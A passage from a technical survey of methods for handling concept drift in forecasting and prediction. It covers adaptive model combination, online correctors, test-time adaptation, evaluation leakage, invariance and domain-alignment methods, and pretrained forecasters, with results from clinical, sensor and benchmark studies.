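Instead of choosing between a short and a long history, a forecaster can train one model on each and combine them. Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023), in *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting*, tested this with global models, which learn from many series at once. They used boosted decision trees and combined the forecasts as follows:

1. Train one model on the latest 200 observations of each series and another on the full history.
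2. When the next true value arrives, compute the squared error of each model's last forecast.
3. Give each model a weight equal to the other model's share of the total squared error.
4. Forecast the next value with the weighted average, and return to step 2.

Suppose the short-history model was wrong by 1 kilowatt in the last hour and the full-history model by 3. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, so weighting the models in inverse proportion to squared error gives the short-history model a weight of 0.9. If the owner has just insulated the building, the forecast shifts toward that model within an hour, without a change detector. But a single unlucky error shifts the weights just as fast.

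A second version changes the weights by a small step of gradient descent after each error. These weights need not add up to one, so they can also correct the forecast when both models are too high or both too low. The size of each change depends on the units of the data. With the published step size of 0.01 and demand of about 60 kilowatts, a single error of 1 kilowatt would change a weight by 1.2, so the manager would have to rescale the data first. The printed formula also uses the squared error where the derivative requires the signed error, so anyone who uses the method should check it against the released code.

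For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained single models that gave older observations less weight. Exponential weights started at 0.9 for the newest observation and shrank by 10% with each step back in time, while linear weights fell by a constant amount. They tested the models on 2,000 simulated series for each of three kinds of drift. Each began as one series and changed into another through a sudden switch, a steady blend, or a random alternation that increasingly favoured the new series. The table shows the mean error (RMSE) over the last 350 of 2,000 steps, with retraining every 50 steps.

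| Method | Sudden switch | Steady blend | Random alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, full history | 0.924 | 0.871 | 1.304 |
| Trees, last 200 observations | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.907 |
| Trees, full history, exponential weights | 0.738 | 0.624 | 1.029 |
| Trees, last 200 observations, linear weights | 0.763 | 0.675 | 0.900 |
| Exponential smoothing, last 200 observations | 0.553 | 0.587 | 0.785 |
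| Two models, weights from last error | 0.581 | 0.554 | 0.772 |
| Two models, weights from gradient descent | 0.406 | 0.363 | 0.717 |

Weighting the training data by age made the tree models more accurate, and the combination that used gradient descent was the most accurate method for every kind of drift. Exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent values the most weight, beat every tree model used alone. This is less surprising because the simulated series followed a simple linear rule, which suits classical methods.

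The evidence for the adaptive weights themselves is weaker. The comparison doesn't include a plain average of the two models, which would show how much the changing weights contribute. Both combinations also average versions trained with exponential and with linear weights, and averaging tends to lower the error by itself. Liu and colleagues say that the old and new series came from the same process with different starting values. If so, the relation between past and future values hardly changed, and the test is little evidence of how the method would handle a change such as new insulation.

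The method takes about twice as much training as a single model. It also needs each true value before it makes the next forecast, which is possible when forecasting one step ahead. With a one-day horizon, the manager can compute the full error only for forecasts made at least 24 hours ago.

### Selecting the relevant past

Weighting data by age gives last winter's data little influence on predictions for the first cold day of this winter. A selection method instead looks for past data that resemble current data. *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting* describes an early selection method for classifiers, RCD, which stores each old classifier with a sample of its training data. When drift is detected, RCD uses a statistical test to compare the newest data with every stored sample. If a sample matches, RCD reuses the classifier stored with it. Otherwise, it keeps the newly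 trained one.

The wireless predictor has no such memory. As a result, after interference tripled and then returned to its old level, it used about 9% more capacity than the policy that had kept its original boundaries, which were correct again. Mahmood and colleagues leave recognizing returning conditions to future work.

Gammell, Thapaliya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Query History*, trained a network to do the selecting. It predicts the label of a new input as follows:

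1. A fixed network turns each past labelled example into a short list of numbers, its key, and stores the key. The example itself can stay on disk.
2. For a new input, a second network produces several queries of the same length as the keys.
3. For each query, the system gives every past example a probability that rises with the similarity between query and key, and draws one example that it has not drawn already.
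4. It loads the drawn examples, and a classifier predicts the label from them and the new input.

The query network and the classifier are trained together on old data and then stay fixed. The system keeps up with change only by adding new labelled examples to the store as they arrive. This avoids retraining but requires a steady supply of labels. The memory for keys grows in proportion to the archive, and ten million keys of 64 numbers take about 2.6 gigabytes.

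Gammell and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews of electronics, with training data from before 2014. They created pure concept drift by changing which reviews counted as positive, from those with more than three stars before 2014 to those with more than one star afterwards. Reviews with two or three stars thus went from negative to positive. The method still lost accuracy after 2014, but less than an ordinary classifier did.

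Retrieval helped only when the system retrieved the labels of past reviews without their text, so it is unclear whether the network found reviews like the new one or just detected that positive labels had become more common. Training was also hard to get right because the classifier could learn to ignore the retrieved examples before the query network learned to find useful ones.

*Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift* applies the same idea to forecasting. The method first trains a forecaster on all the history, then searches for the past time steps most useful for the recent distribution and trains a small additional network on them. This lowered the base model's error by 8.4%.

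### Updating a model after every observation

Online learning changes a model slightly whenever a new true value arrives. Recursive least squares, a standard method from signal processing, does this for linear models without storing any past data. It keeps a list of weights w, one for each input in x, and a matrix P that describes how uncertain they are. When the true value y arrives, it computes

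g = Px/(λ + xᵀPx)

w_new = w + g · (y − wᵀx)

P_new = (P − g xᵀP)/λ

The gain g determines how far the latest error moves each weight. The forgetting factor λ, which is at most 1, reduces each observation's influence by the same proportion at every step. The weights are based on roughly the last 100 observations when λ = 0.99, roughly the last 10,000 when λ = 0.9999, and all of them when λ = 1.

Suppose the manager only corrects the old model's forecasts by a constant. With λ = 0.99, the gain settles at 0.01, so the correction changes each hour by 1% of the latest error. If insulation lowers demand by 10 kilowatts, the correction reaches 6.3 kilowatts after 100 updates. With λ = 0.9999, it would reach about 0.1 kilowatts, but it would also respond much less to noise.

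In *Training on the Future*, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) avoid choosing a single λ by running six such correctors with different values and taking the median of their forecasts and the uncorrected one. Using whichever corrector had recently done best worked much worse, because its errors could be measured only after the forecast horizon had passed, and it kept producing bad forecasts until then. This method's error was 2.75 on one transformer dataset, compared with 1.17 for the median, and 10.52 on the weather data, compared with 0.80.

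### Training on answers from the future

Methods that update during the test can score misleadingly well if the experiment lets them train on future values. Suppose a model forecasts the next 24 hours at midnight. Many experiments let it train on all 24 true values at 1 a.m., just before its next forecast, although 23 of them still lie in the future. The next forecast covers those same 23 hours plus one more, so the model has already trained on 23 of the 24 values it is about to predict.

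Fentazi and colleagues trace this practice to experiments modelled on FSNet, an influential online forecaster from 2023. To measure the practice's effect, they ran the same methods with immediate updates and with updates delayed until the full horizon had passed. The delay raised the error of a simple correction, which adds a running average of past errors, by 83% on one model's forecasts and 110% on another's. Three simple correctors beat a forecast that repeats the last value when they were updated immediately, but none of them did with the delay.

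*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), a study of predictions on networks, gives a general rule that prevents the error. A model may receive a label that summarises a period only if the period ended no later than the time of the prediction. The rule assumes that the label is available as soon as the period ends, which is optimistic for a forecaster in use, because meters report late and someone may have to check the readings.

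The error can also be easy to miss when a program groups its forecasts. Suppose it forecasts the next 96 hours once an hour, and after every 24 forecasts it updates on all their targets before starting the next group. Those targets span 119 hours, 95 of which are still in the future when the next group starts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, find this kind of overlap in COSA, a recent adaptation method. Fentazi and colleagues, however, describe COSA's evaluation as free of leakage.

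Some newer online methods adjust the model while waiting for new labels. *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes one called PROCEED, which compares the current input window with the latest one whose true future values are all known. It uses the difference to estimate how conditions have changed since then, and adjusts the model's parameters accordingly.

### Forgetting

A model trained only on fresh data can become inaccurate under older conditions, which is called forgetting. Suppose the manager fits a straight line to demand and updates it with λ = 0.999, a memory of about six weeks. By the end of July the line describes temperatures around 28 °C, where demand rises by about 4 kilowatts per degree. Extended to −2 °C, it predicts about −60 kilowatts, but the building needs 120. The manager had winter data, but the updates have removed its influence. A flexible network can also forget winter conditions,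 because training on summer data changes the weights that produced its winter forecasts.

In *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) updated different parts of a trained forecaster during the test. On hourly data from an electricity transformer (ETTh1), with a horizon of 720 hours, the error was 0.786 with the forecaster unchanged, 0.832 when they updated all of its weights, and 0.840 when they updated only its main layers, the encoder. Updating only the normalisation layers gave an error of 0.776, slightly lower than that of the unchanged forecaster.

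Kim and colleagues think that the updates probably overwrote what the forecaster had learned from its long training. The results are consistent with that explanation, but noisy updates from few examples could have the same effect. Telling these explanations apart would require a test in which old conditions return. On a second transformer dataset, updating all the weights barely changed the error, from 0.415 to 0.414.

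One remedy is replay, which mixes stored older examples into every update. DSOF, another method that *Unmix Drift* describes, has a fast part that adapts to the latest data and a slow part that trains on complete, replayed examples. Replay needs storage and extra training, and it brings back the risk that the model will learn outdated patterns. The other common remedy is to leave the old model unchanged and train only a small addition to it.

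### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to the data it meets in use. Kim and colleagues' method, TAFAS, leaves the forecaster frozen and adds one small module that corrects its input and another that corrects its output. It does not wait for the whole horizon to pass before it learns from a forecast. With a horizon of 96 hours, it works like this:

1. Find the strongest cycle in the latest lookback window with a Fourier transform. Suppose it is 24 hours.
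2. Forecast every hour as usual, and wait until the first 24 hours of the first forecast's horizon have passed.
3. Compare that part of the forecast with the true values. Add the error of the latest older group of forecasts whose full horizons are known.
4. Change the two modules to reduce the sum of these errors.
5. Repeat the forecasts with the changed modules, and replace the parts that still lie in the future.

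Each module computes

corrected x = x + tanh(α) · (Wx + b)

W and b start at zero, so the module initially changes nothing. The learned number α controls how much of the correction passes through. Every variable has its own W, b and α.

Kim and colleagues tested TAFAS with six forecasters on seven datasets. At a horizon of 336 steps, TAFAS lowered the average error of iTransformer by 4.95% and that of the linear model DLinear by 5.20%. At 720 steps, the reductions were 5.76% and 6.30%. The largest gain was on exchange rates, where the error of a linear regression fell from 0.836 to 0.583 at 720 steps. On weekly influenza data, TAFAS did not improve PatchTST at any horizon.

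TAFAS also beat two online methods, FSNet and OneNet, on four of five datasets when forecasting 720 steps ahead. On 15-minute transformer data, its error was 0.512, compared with 1.641 for FSNet and 1.593 for OneNet. The online methods learn only from the stream, while TAFAS starts from a forecaster trained on the archive, so the result is as much evidence for keeping the old model as it is for TAFAS.

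In step 5, the revised forecast for days two to four appears only after day one is over. By then, the frozen forecaster could make a new forecast with day one in its lookback window. Wang and colleagues found that the new forecast was generally more accurate than the revised one, so the observed part of the horizon is often more useful as input than as a training signal.

They then restricted TAFAS to forecasts whose full horizon had passed. On ETTh1 this made little difference up to 336 steps. At 720 steps it raised iTransformer's error from 0.659 to 0.676 but slightly lowered PatchTST's. The gains over the frozen forecaster were small but consistent. On ETTh2, for example, DLinear's error fell from 0.232 to 0.231 at 96 steps and from 0.409 to 0.383 at 720.

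Wang and colleagues also propose a smaller module that corrects the strength and timing of each frequency. On the transformer data at 96 steps, it has 2,758 trainable parameters, compared with 130,382 for TAFAS. It was the best or second-best method in most tests, but it was not always faster, because it adds Fourier transforms.

### A stricter comparison

Fentazi and colleagues ran TAFAS and three later methods from their released code, with a proper delay for labels. PETSA uses smaller modules than TAFAS, COSA corrects only the output, and DynaTTA adjusts the size of its updates to how much the input has shifted. Each method corrected the 24-step forecasts of a frozen PatchTST trained on the first quarter of each record. The table gives the mean squared error.

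| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen forecaster | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| Six recursive correctors, median | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
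| Online linear forecaster, mixed with the frozen one | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | not run | not run |

All four published methods improved on the frozen forecaster on ETTm1, but simply repeating the value from a day earlier gave an error of 0.963, lower than all of them except DynaTTA. On the other datasets, their largest statistically significant gain over the frozen forecaster was 0.5%, for TAFAS on Traffic. On Electricity, all four were significantly worse than the frozen forecaster.

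The simple linear methods did at least as well in most cases and needed less computing. An update took 0.056 milliseconds for the recursive correctors, about 7 for the online linear forecaster, 5 to 8 for TAFAS and about 150 for DynaTTA on the transformer data. The linear forecaster uses the entire lookback window for every variable, so it was impractical for datasets with hundreds of variables.

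On ETTh2, when labels arrived 96 steps after a forecast instead of 24, COSA's error rose to 2.130 and the recursive correctors' error rose to 1.746. The mixed linear forecaster was the only method that did not become harmful. Its weights depend on recent errors, so when its own forecasts got worse, it returned most of the weight to the frozen model.

These results look less favourable than those of Wang and colleagues, who found steady gains with TAFAS under similarly strict timing. The horizon probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues tested horizons of 96 to 720 steps, and the gains in their tests and the original ones were largest at long horizons, which Fentazi and colleagues did not test. However, a forecaster trained on only the first quarter of the record should have more room for improvement than one trained on 70% of it.

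How the frozen forecaster was trained affected the error more than any of the corrections did. On the same split of the Electricity data, the same PatchTST architecture had an error of 119.6 when trained with Fentazi and colleagues' own settings and 4.76 when trained with the settings released with the published methods.

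## Do learned representations stay useful when conditions change?

Several methods in the previous section froze an old forecaster and corrected its output. Another option is to keep most of a network and refit only its last layer, called the head. The earlier layers, called the encoder, turn an input into a list of features, its representation. The head computes the prediction from those features and usually has far fewer parameters than the encoder. If the features stay useful when conditions change, a few new examples are enough to refit the head.

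Demand in the office building was 40 + 0.2(T − 18)² kilowatts at a temperature of T °C. Suppose an encoder learned the feature (T − 18)² from years of records, and the head multiplies it by 0.2 and adds 40. Insulation then halves the effect of temperature. The manager can fit a new head, 40 + 0.1 × feature, from two new readings, 40 kilowatts at 18 °C and 50 at 8 °C. The new head correctly predicts 80 kilowatts at −2 °C, where the old one predicts 120, even though neither new reading was taken at so low a temperature. Real readings are noisy, so the manager would need more than two, but still far fewer than to learn the curve from scratch.

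A learned representation stays useful only if its encoder learned features that remain predictive when conditions change. Ordinary training keeps any feature that lowers the error on the archived data, including features that will later stop being predictive.

### Looking for relations that hold in every period

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features whose relation to the target is the same in several environments, such as periods recorded under different conditions. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain it with a target y and two inputs. The input x₁ is a cause of y, and x₂ is an effect of it:

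y = x₁ + noise of variance σ²

x₂ = y + noise of variance 1

The variance of x₁ is also σ². In the office, x₁ could be the heat lost through the walls, and x₂ the temperature of the supply cable, which warms up under load. Suppose the archive covers two periods, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. The best linear weights are:

| Inputs used | Weights, σ² = 10 | Weights, σ² = 20 | Squared error, σ² = 10 |
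|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| x₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 |

Ordinary training relies almost entirely on x₂, because this cuts the error from 10 to about 0.9. But if a new cable sensor reads 20 units too high, the predictions are off by about 18 units and the squared error is about 330. The model that uses only x₁ still has an error of 10. Its weight is also the only one that is the same in both periods, and IRM looks for this kind of stability. The practical version of the method minimises

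Σ over environments of [ error + λ · (slope of the error when the output is rescaled)² ]

The slope measures how the model's error in an environment changes when all its outputs are multiplied by a number w that moves away from 1. If the slope is zero, no rescaling would improve the model in that environment. In the example, the best weight for a model that uses only x₂ is 0.95 in one period and 0.98 in the other, so no single nonzero weight gives a zero slope in both. Any other linear model that gives x₂ some weight also has a nonzero slope in at least one period.

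The penalty can only remove relations that varied within the archive. If the cable sensor was steady for ten years and starts to drift next year, its relation to demand looks invariant in the archive. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that IRM's main guarantee also covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse environments. In Zhao and colleagues' forecasting tests, described earlier, IRM made almost no difference once the model used RevIN.

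GroupDRO, a related method, minimises the error in the worst training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this kind of training amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors, so in the example it would still rely on x₂.

### Making old and new features look alike

IRM is a method for domain generalisation, which trains on several environments so that a model works in an unseen one. Alignment methods can also use unlabelled data from the new conditions. Like the gas-sensor method described earlier, they add λ times a distance between archived and fresh features to the prediction error on the archive. They differ mainly in how they measure that distance. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. In Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, the distance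 is

‖C_old − C_fresh‖² / (4d²)

where d is the number of features and the numerator adds up the squared differences between all entries. If two features have a variance of 1 in both periods but their covariance falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the distance is 2 · 0.6²/16 = 0.045. The prediction error has to stay in the loss, because otherwise the network could reduce the distance to zero by mapping every input to the same point. In tests on photographs of objects from three sources, the method raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%.

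*Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses the same distance for radiation detectors. This distance ignores the averages of the features, so a sensor error that only shifts a feature by a constant does not change it. Some versions of CORAL therefore match the averages too. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL may also fail to preserve structure beyond variances and covariances.

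Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences in shape. It uses a similarity between two feature values a and b, for example exp(−(a − b)²/2), which is 1 if they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the archive + average similarity within the fresh data − 2 · average similarity between the two

Suppose a feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability in the archive. In the fresh data, it is 0 with probability 3/4, −2 with probability 1/8, and +2 with probability 1/8. Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the CORAL loss is 0, but MMD² is 0.57 + 0.64 − 2 · 0.53 = 0.15.

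Adversarial alignment learns the distance with a classifier. The detector D3, described earlier, raises an alarm when a classifier can tell old rows from new ones. Adversarial training instead changes the encoder until the classifier fails:

1. The encoder computes features for a mixture of archived and fresh inputs.
2. The head predicts the labels of the archived inputs, and a domain classifier guesses for every input whether it is old or fresh.
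3. Training improves both at their tasks by sending a correction backwards through the network.
4. Between the domain classifier and the encoder, a gradient reversal layer multiplies this correction by −λ. The encoder therefore changes in the direction that makes the domain classifier worse.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer. According to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the aim is to learn features that predict the label but do not reveal which domain an input came from.

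### When alignment fails

Alignment compares only the features, so it cannot respond to a change in P(Y|X), such as the one caused by new insulation. A detector that monitors only the inputs has the same limitation.

Alignment can do harm if the mix of labels changes, as in the example of the gas batch that was mostly ethanol. In the manager's balanced archive, half of all hours are peak hours, compared with 5% in the real stream. If alignment gives the features exactly the same distribution in both, the head flags the same share of hours in both. A head that labels every archive hour correctly then flags half of the real hours, so at least 45% of its answers on the real stream are wrong.

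The distribution of a useful feature can change. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance of x₁ is 10 in one period and 20 in the other, so a method that requires equal distributions would distort or discard x₁, the only input worth keeping.

### A test on intensive-care patients

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested these methods on adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. To protect privacy, the database only gives a three-year period for each patient: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 or 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted four outcomes:

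- death in hospital within seven days
- a stay of more than three further days
- invasive ventilation within 24 hours
- sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within seven days

The main score was AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier for drift detectors. Here it measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

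The researchers first compared networks trained on 2008–2010 with networks trained on each later period, which separates the effect of a model's age from the difficulty of the test years. The old networks' largest loss was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101). The long-stay task also showed a clear shift, while the other two tasks changed less.

Adding data up to 2016 improved AUROC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049. The pooled networks still scored up to 0.071 lower than networks trained only on 2017–2019 data, despite training on more than twice as many patients. Death and ventilation were exceptions. Training the 2017–2019 networks required labels from that period, so a hospital could not have used them at its start. They show only how much room there was for improvement.

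Guo and colleagues then trained models on data from 2008–2016 with IRM, CORAL, MMD, adversarial alignment and GroupDRO, using the year groups as environments. They also tested the three alignment methods with an additional 100 to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. None of the methods consistently beat ordinary training on the same years. Some models were significantly better and others significantly worse, but all the differences were small, and the number of unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference. Tuning usually chose a λ so small that it barely affected training. Because the tuning data came from 2014–2016, this process might not have favoured models that were robust to later changes, but larger values of λ did not help in 2017–2019 either.

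The next table restates the sepsis results for a group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The model raises an alarm when it estimates a patient's risk to be above 10%.

| Training data | Test years | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, adversarial alignment with 1,500 unlabelled recent patients | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
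| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Alignment avoided one false alarm per 100 patients. Training on the recent period avoided six but missed one more case.

Guo and colleagues did not investigate what had changed. They cite other work in which alignment failed when the outcome rate, or the relation between features and outcome, had shifted. The share of patients with sepsis fell only from 12.7% to 10.6%, so a change in the relation between features and outcome seems the more likely explanation here.

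### A known change in the records

Alignment did a little better when the cause of the shift was known. In October 2015, US health care switched to a new and much larger set of diagnosis codes. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, predicted heart failure and stroke from insurance claims of patients with coronary artery disease. They translated the old codes into new ones with an official mapping, then weighted each earlier patient so that code frequencies matched those from October to December 2015. An extra loss term pulled the representations of earlier and later patients together.

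For heart failure, this method raised the AUPRC of four standard networks by 0.002 to 0.018 at all three prediction horizons, from 90 to 360 days. AUPRC is the average precision of the alarms over all levels of recall. The comparison networks were trained only on older patients, so part of the gain may come from having any recent records at all rather than from the weights or the alignment.

### Phones, wristbands and cattle collars

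Tests on wearable sensors also give little support to invariance methods. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected phone and Fitbit data from students at a Korean university in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and 53,139 self-reports of mood, stress and similar states. Models predicted whether each report would be high or low. The table gives the average AUROC of the best models of each type.

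| Test | Ordinary training | Domain generalisation | Unsupervised adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other students, same year | 0.557 | 0.561 | 0.571 |
| A year not used for training | 0.538 | 0.542 | 0.529 |

Adaptation did best on new students from the same year and worst on a different year. All scores were close to 0.5, so there was little predictive signal to preserve. Zhang and colleagues stress that the comparison does not isolate the effect of time, because the students, phones and study protocols differed between years. Some tests also used models trained on a later year to predict an earlier one.

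Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drop in a study of beef cattle, *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*. They trained models to tell from sensor data whether a cow was lying or standing. Collars measured movement, a capsule in the stomach measured temperature and rumination, and a weather station recorded outdoor conditions. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for lying and standing.

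| Sensors | New animals, 2024 | New animals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Collar | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Collar and weather | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Collar and stomach capsule | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| All | 0.89 | 0.49 |

Both columns show results for animals that were not in the training data, so new animals alone do not explain the drop. The model with all sensors was the best in 2024 but did worse than the collar-only model in 2025. Cows stood 80% of the time in these data, so a model that always answers "standing" would score about 0.44.

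The additional sensors resemble x₂ in Arjovsky and colleagues' example because they predicted posture well under the training conditions, but the relation did not last. In 2025, the model's accuracy had collapsed, but the capsule's activity signal was still its most influential input. A simple classifier could tell the two years apart with an AUROC of 0.99 using all the sensors and 0.69 using movement alone.

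The study covered only nine mornings in the summer of 2024 and three in August 2025. Weather readings could therefore be almost enough to identify the day, much as a gas sensor's baseline was enough to identify the recording date in the wind-tunnel data. More varied training days might have prevented some of the damage. The two postures were also harder to tell apart in the 2025 data, which accounts for part of the drop.

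### Encoders pretrained on hospital records

Pretraining takes a different approach. It does not try to remove unstable features, but learns broad ones from a large unlabelled archive. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, used this approach on electronic health records (EHR) from Stanford's hospitals:

1. Write each patient's history as a sequence of days, each with a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures.
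2. Train a network to predict the next day's codes from the days before.
3. Freeze the network and use it to turn a patient's history into 800 numbers.
4. For each outcome, fit a logistic regression to these numbers. This is the head.

The baseline was logistic regression on count features, which mark the codes that occurred in the last day, week, month or earlier. Both heads were trained on patients from 2009–2012 and tested on patients up to 2021. The table shows how much AUROC fell relative to 2009–2012.

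| Outcome | Test years | Count features | Pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of at least seven days | Average of 2013–2016 and 2017–2021 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

The study's main result is an average fall of 3% for the encoder and 7% for count features after five to nine years. This average covers only the tasks with a clear decline, long stays and intensive care. It excludes readmission, where the encoder lost more. Except for readmission, the encoder had a higher AUROC both in the training years and later. Calibration results were mixed.

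Pretraining probably contributed, because networks of the same design trained from scratch on each outcome never had a better AUROC than the pretrained ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that relations between codes change less over time than the relation between any one code and an outcome.

In a second experiment, they increased the pretraining data from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients, and the transformer version of the encoder became more accurate and more robust. But the smallest set ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, while the later test years were 2020 and 2021. They acknowledge that the larger sets were also closer in time to the test data, which may explain some of the improvement. The comparison of GraphCast versions with different training cutoffs had the same problem.

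In the experiment with the 3% and 7% figures, both the encoder and the head stayed fixed after 2012, so it doesn't test refitting the head on fresh data. Lyu and colleagues did test this, using recordings from one mouse. They fitted a new linear decoder every day on top of a frozen network, and including older sessions in the pretraining data helped a little.

*Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) compared models that predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years, using records of 1.1 million patients in England. A transformer, whose learned features were not frozen, used the full sequence of medical events, while established risk formulas and random forests used a short list of predictors chosen by experts. All the models got worse on later years and on other regions,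 but the transformer stayed the most accurate. The study also found that updating a model with recent data can improve its ranking of patients but still leave its estimated risks too high or too low if the disease has become more or less common.

### Architecture and frozen encoders

In July 2026, Holzinger and Colletti compared many network designs on school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon product reviews from 2014 to 2023, and abstracts of scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025. None of these datasets are time series. For each cutoff date, they trained every network on all earlier data and tested it on every later period. They defined decay as the difference between a network's performance in the last training period and its average performance in later ones.

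On the portraits, where the task was to predict sex, the networks had these results, averaged over all cutoffs:

| Network | Accuracy in later years | Decay in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 79.0% | 13.7 |
| Large residual network | 76.1% | 13.9 |
| Best of nine frozen pretrained encoders in later years | 70.6% | 9.2 |
| Frozen pretrained encoder with the least decay | 57.9% | 7.9 |
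| Smallest fully connected network | 62.3% | 7.1 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that networks that pick up sharp local details, such as convolutional ones, fit the training years best and lose accuracy fastest, while frozen encoders are steadier. But the steadier networks were also less accurate than the others in later years. A network that starts at 66% accuracy has less room to fall than one that starts at 93%, because guessing gives 50%.

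The ranking by decay also depends on the cutoff. When the training portraits ended in 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 16.7. For cutoffs in 1978 and 2012, every family did better on average in later years than in the last training year, so these numbers also depend on how difficult the test years are. The encoders' low accuracy may be partly due to the 32-by-32-pixel images, which are far smaller than the photographs such encoders usually train on.

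On the reviews, frozen encoders again lost less accuracy on average than networks trained on the task, but most of the frozen encoders had larger errors in later years. On the abstracts, nearly all designs lost about three points. All the text networks, including the trained ones, took the output of a pretrained language model as input, so these comparisons provide little evidence about networks trained entirely on old text.

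For someone choosing a model, the accuracy expected at the time of use matters more than the decay. Guo and colleagues note in the 2023 study that a hospital might still care about decay, because its staff may distrust a model that performs worse than promised.

Refitting the head can also help without fresh labels. Jeong and colleagues took networks trained on pre-1970 portraits from the same collection, kept their features, and fitted a new head using their own method of weighting past periods. This improved accuracy on portraits after 1970 for a wide range of training methods, though not for GroupDRO or for SwaV, which pretrains without labels. Refitting took little computing because the encoder did not have to train again.

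## Do forecasting models pretrained on large archives escape the problem?

Refitting the last layer of an old network still takes some new labels, though fewer than training from scratch. A time-series foundation model is supposed to need none. Its developers train one network on a huge collection of series from many domains, and users then apply it to series outside that collection without changing its weights, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The office manager could give such a model the last three weeks of hourly demand and get a forecast for tomorrow without training anything.

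### How a pretrained forecaster works

Two of the best-known models are Chronos, from Amazon, and TimesFM, from Google. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, explain, TimesFM groups neighbouring values into patches and outputs future values directly, while Chronos turns values into a fixed set of categories, much as a language model turns text into tokens. Chronos works roughly as follows:

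1. Take a stretch of a series from the training collection and divide it by its average size. The window 19, 21, 19, 21 becomes 0.95, 1.05, 0.95, 1.05.
2. Sort each scaled value into one of a few thousand narrow bins, and replace it with the number of its bin.
3. Train a transformer to give a probability to every bin for the next value. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct bin, so p = 0.9 costs 0.11 and p = 0.1 costs 2.30.
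4. To forecast, freeze the network, feed it the recent window, draw a next value from the predicted probabilities, add it to the window and repeat. Many such runs give a range of possible futures.

The forecast depends on the input window, so a shift that already appears there affects the forecast at once, much as with RevIN. Varied training data should also make the model somewhat resistant to drift. The building's own archive may not contain a single change of tenants, but a collection of millions of series contains many jumps and slow declines, from which a network can learn how series usually continue after such an event.

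This protection is incomplete. A window can't include a change that happens after it ends, and a window that spans a change mixes data from old and new conditions. The training collection also has a cutoff date, so what counts as a usual continuation may go out of date.

### The charge of a category error

A single network can learn images in general because some rules hold in every picture, such as that a cat remains a cat when it moves to the left of the frame. Dai, Cai and colleagues (February 2026) argued in *Position* that time series have no such common rules, so the search for a universal forecaster rests on a category error. They call images a modality and time series a container, a list of times and values that can hold anything. For example, a reading that drops to zero and stays there means a lost connection in a battery sensor but closing time in a shop.

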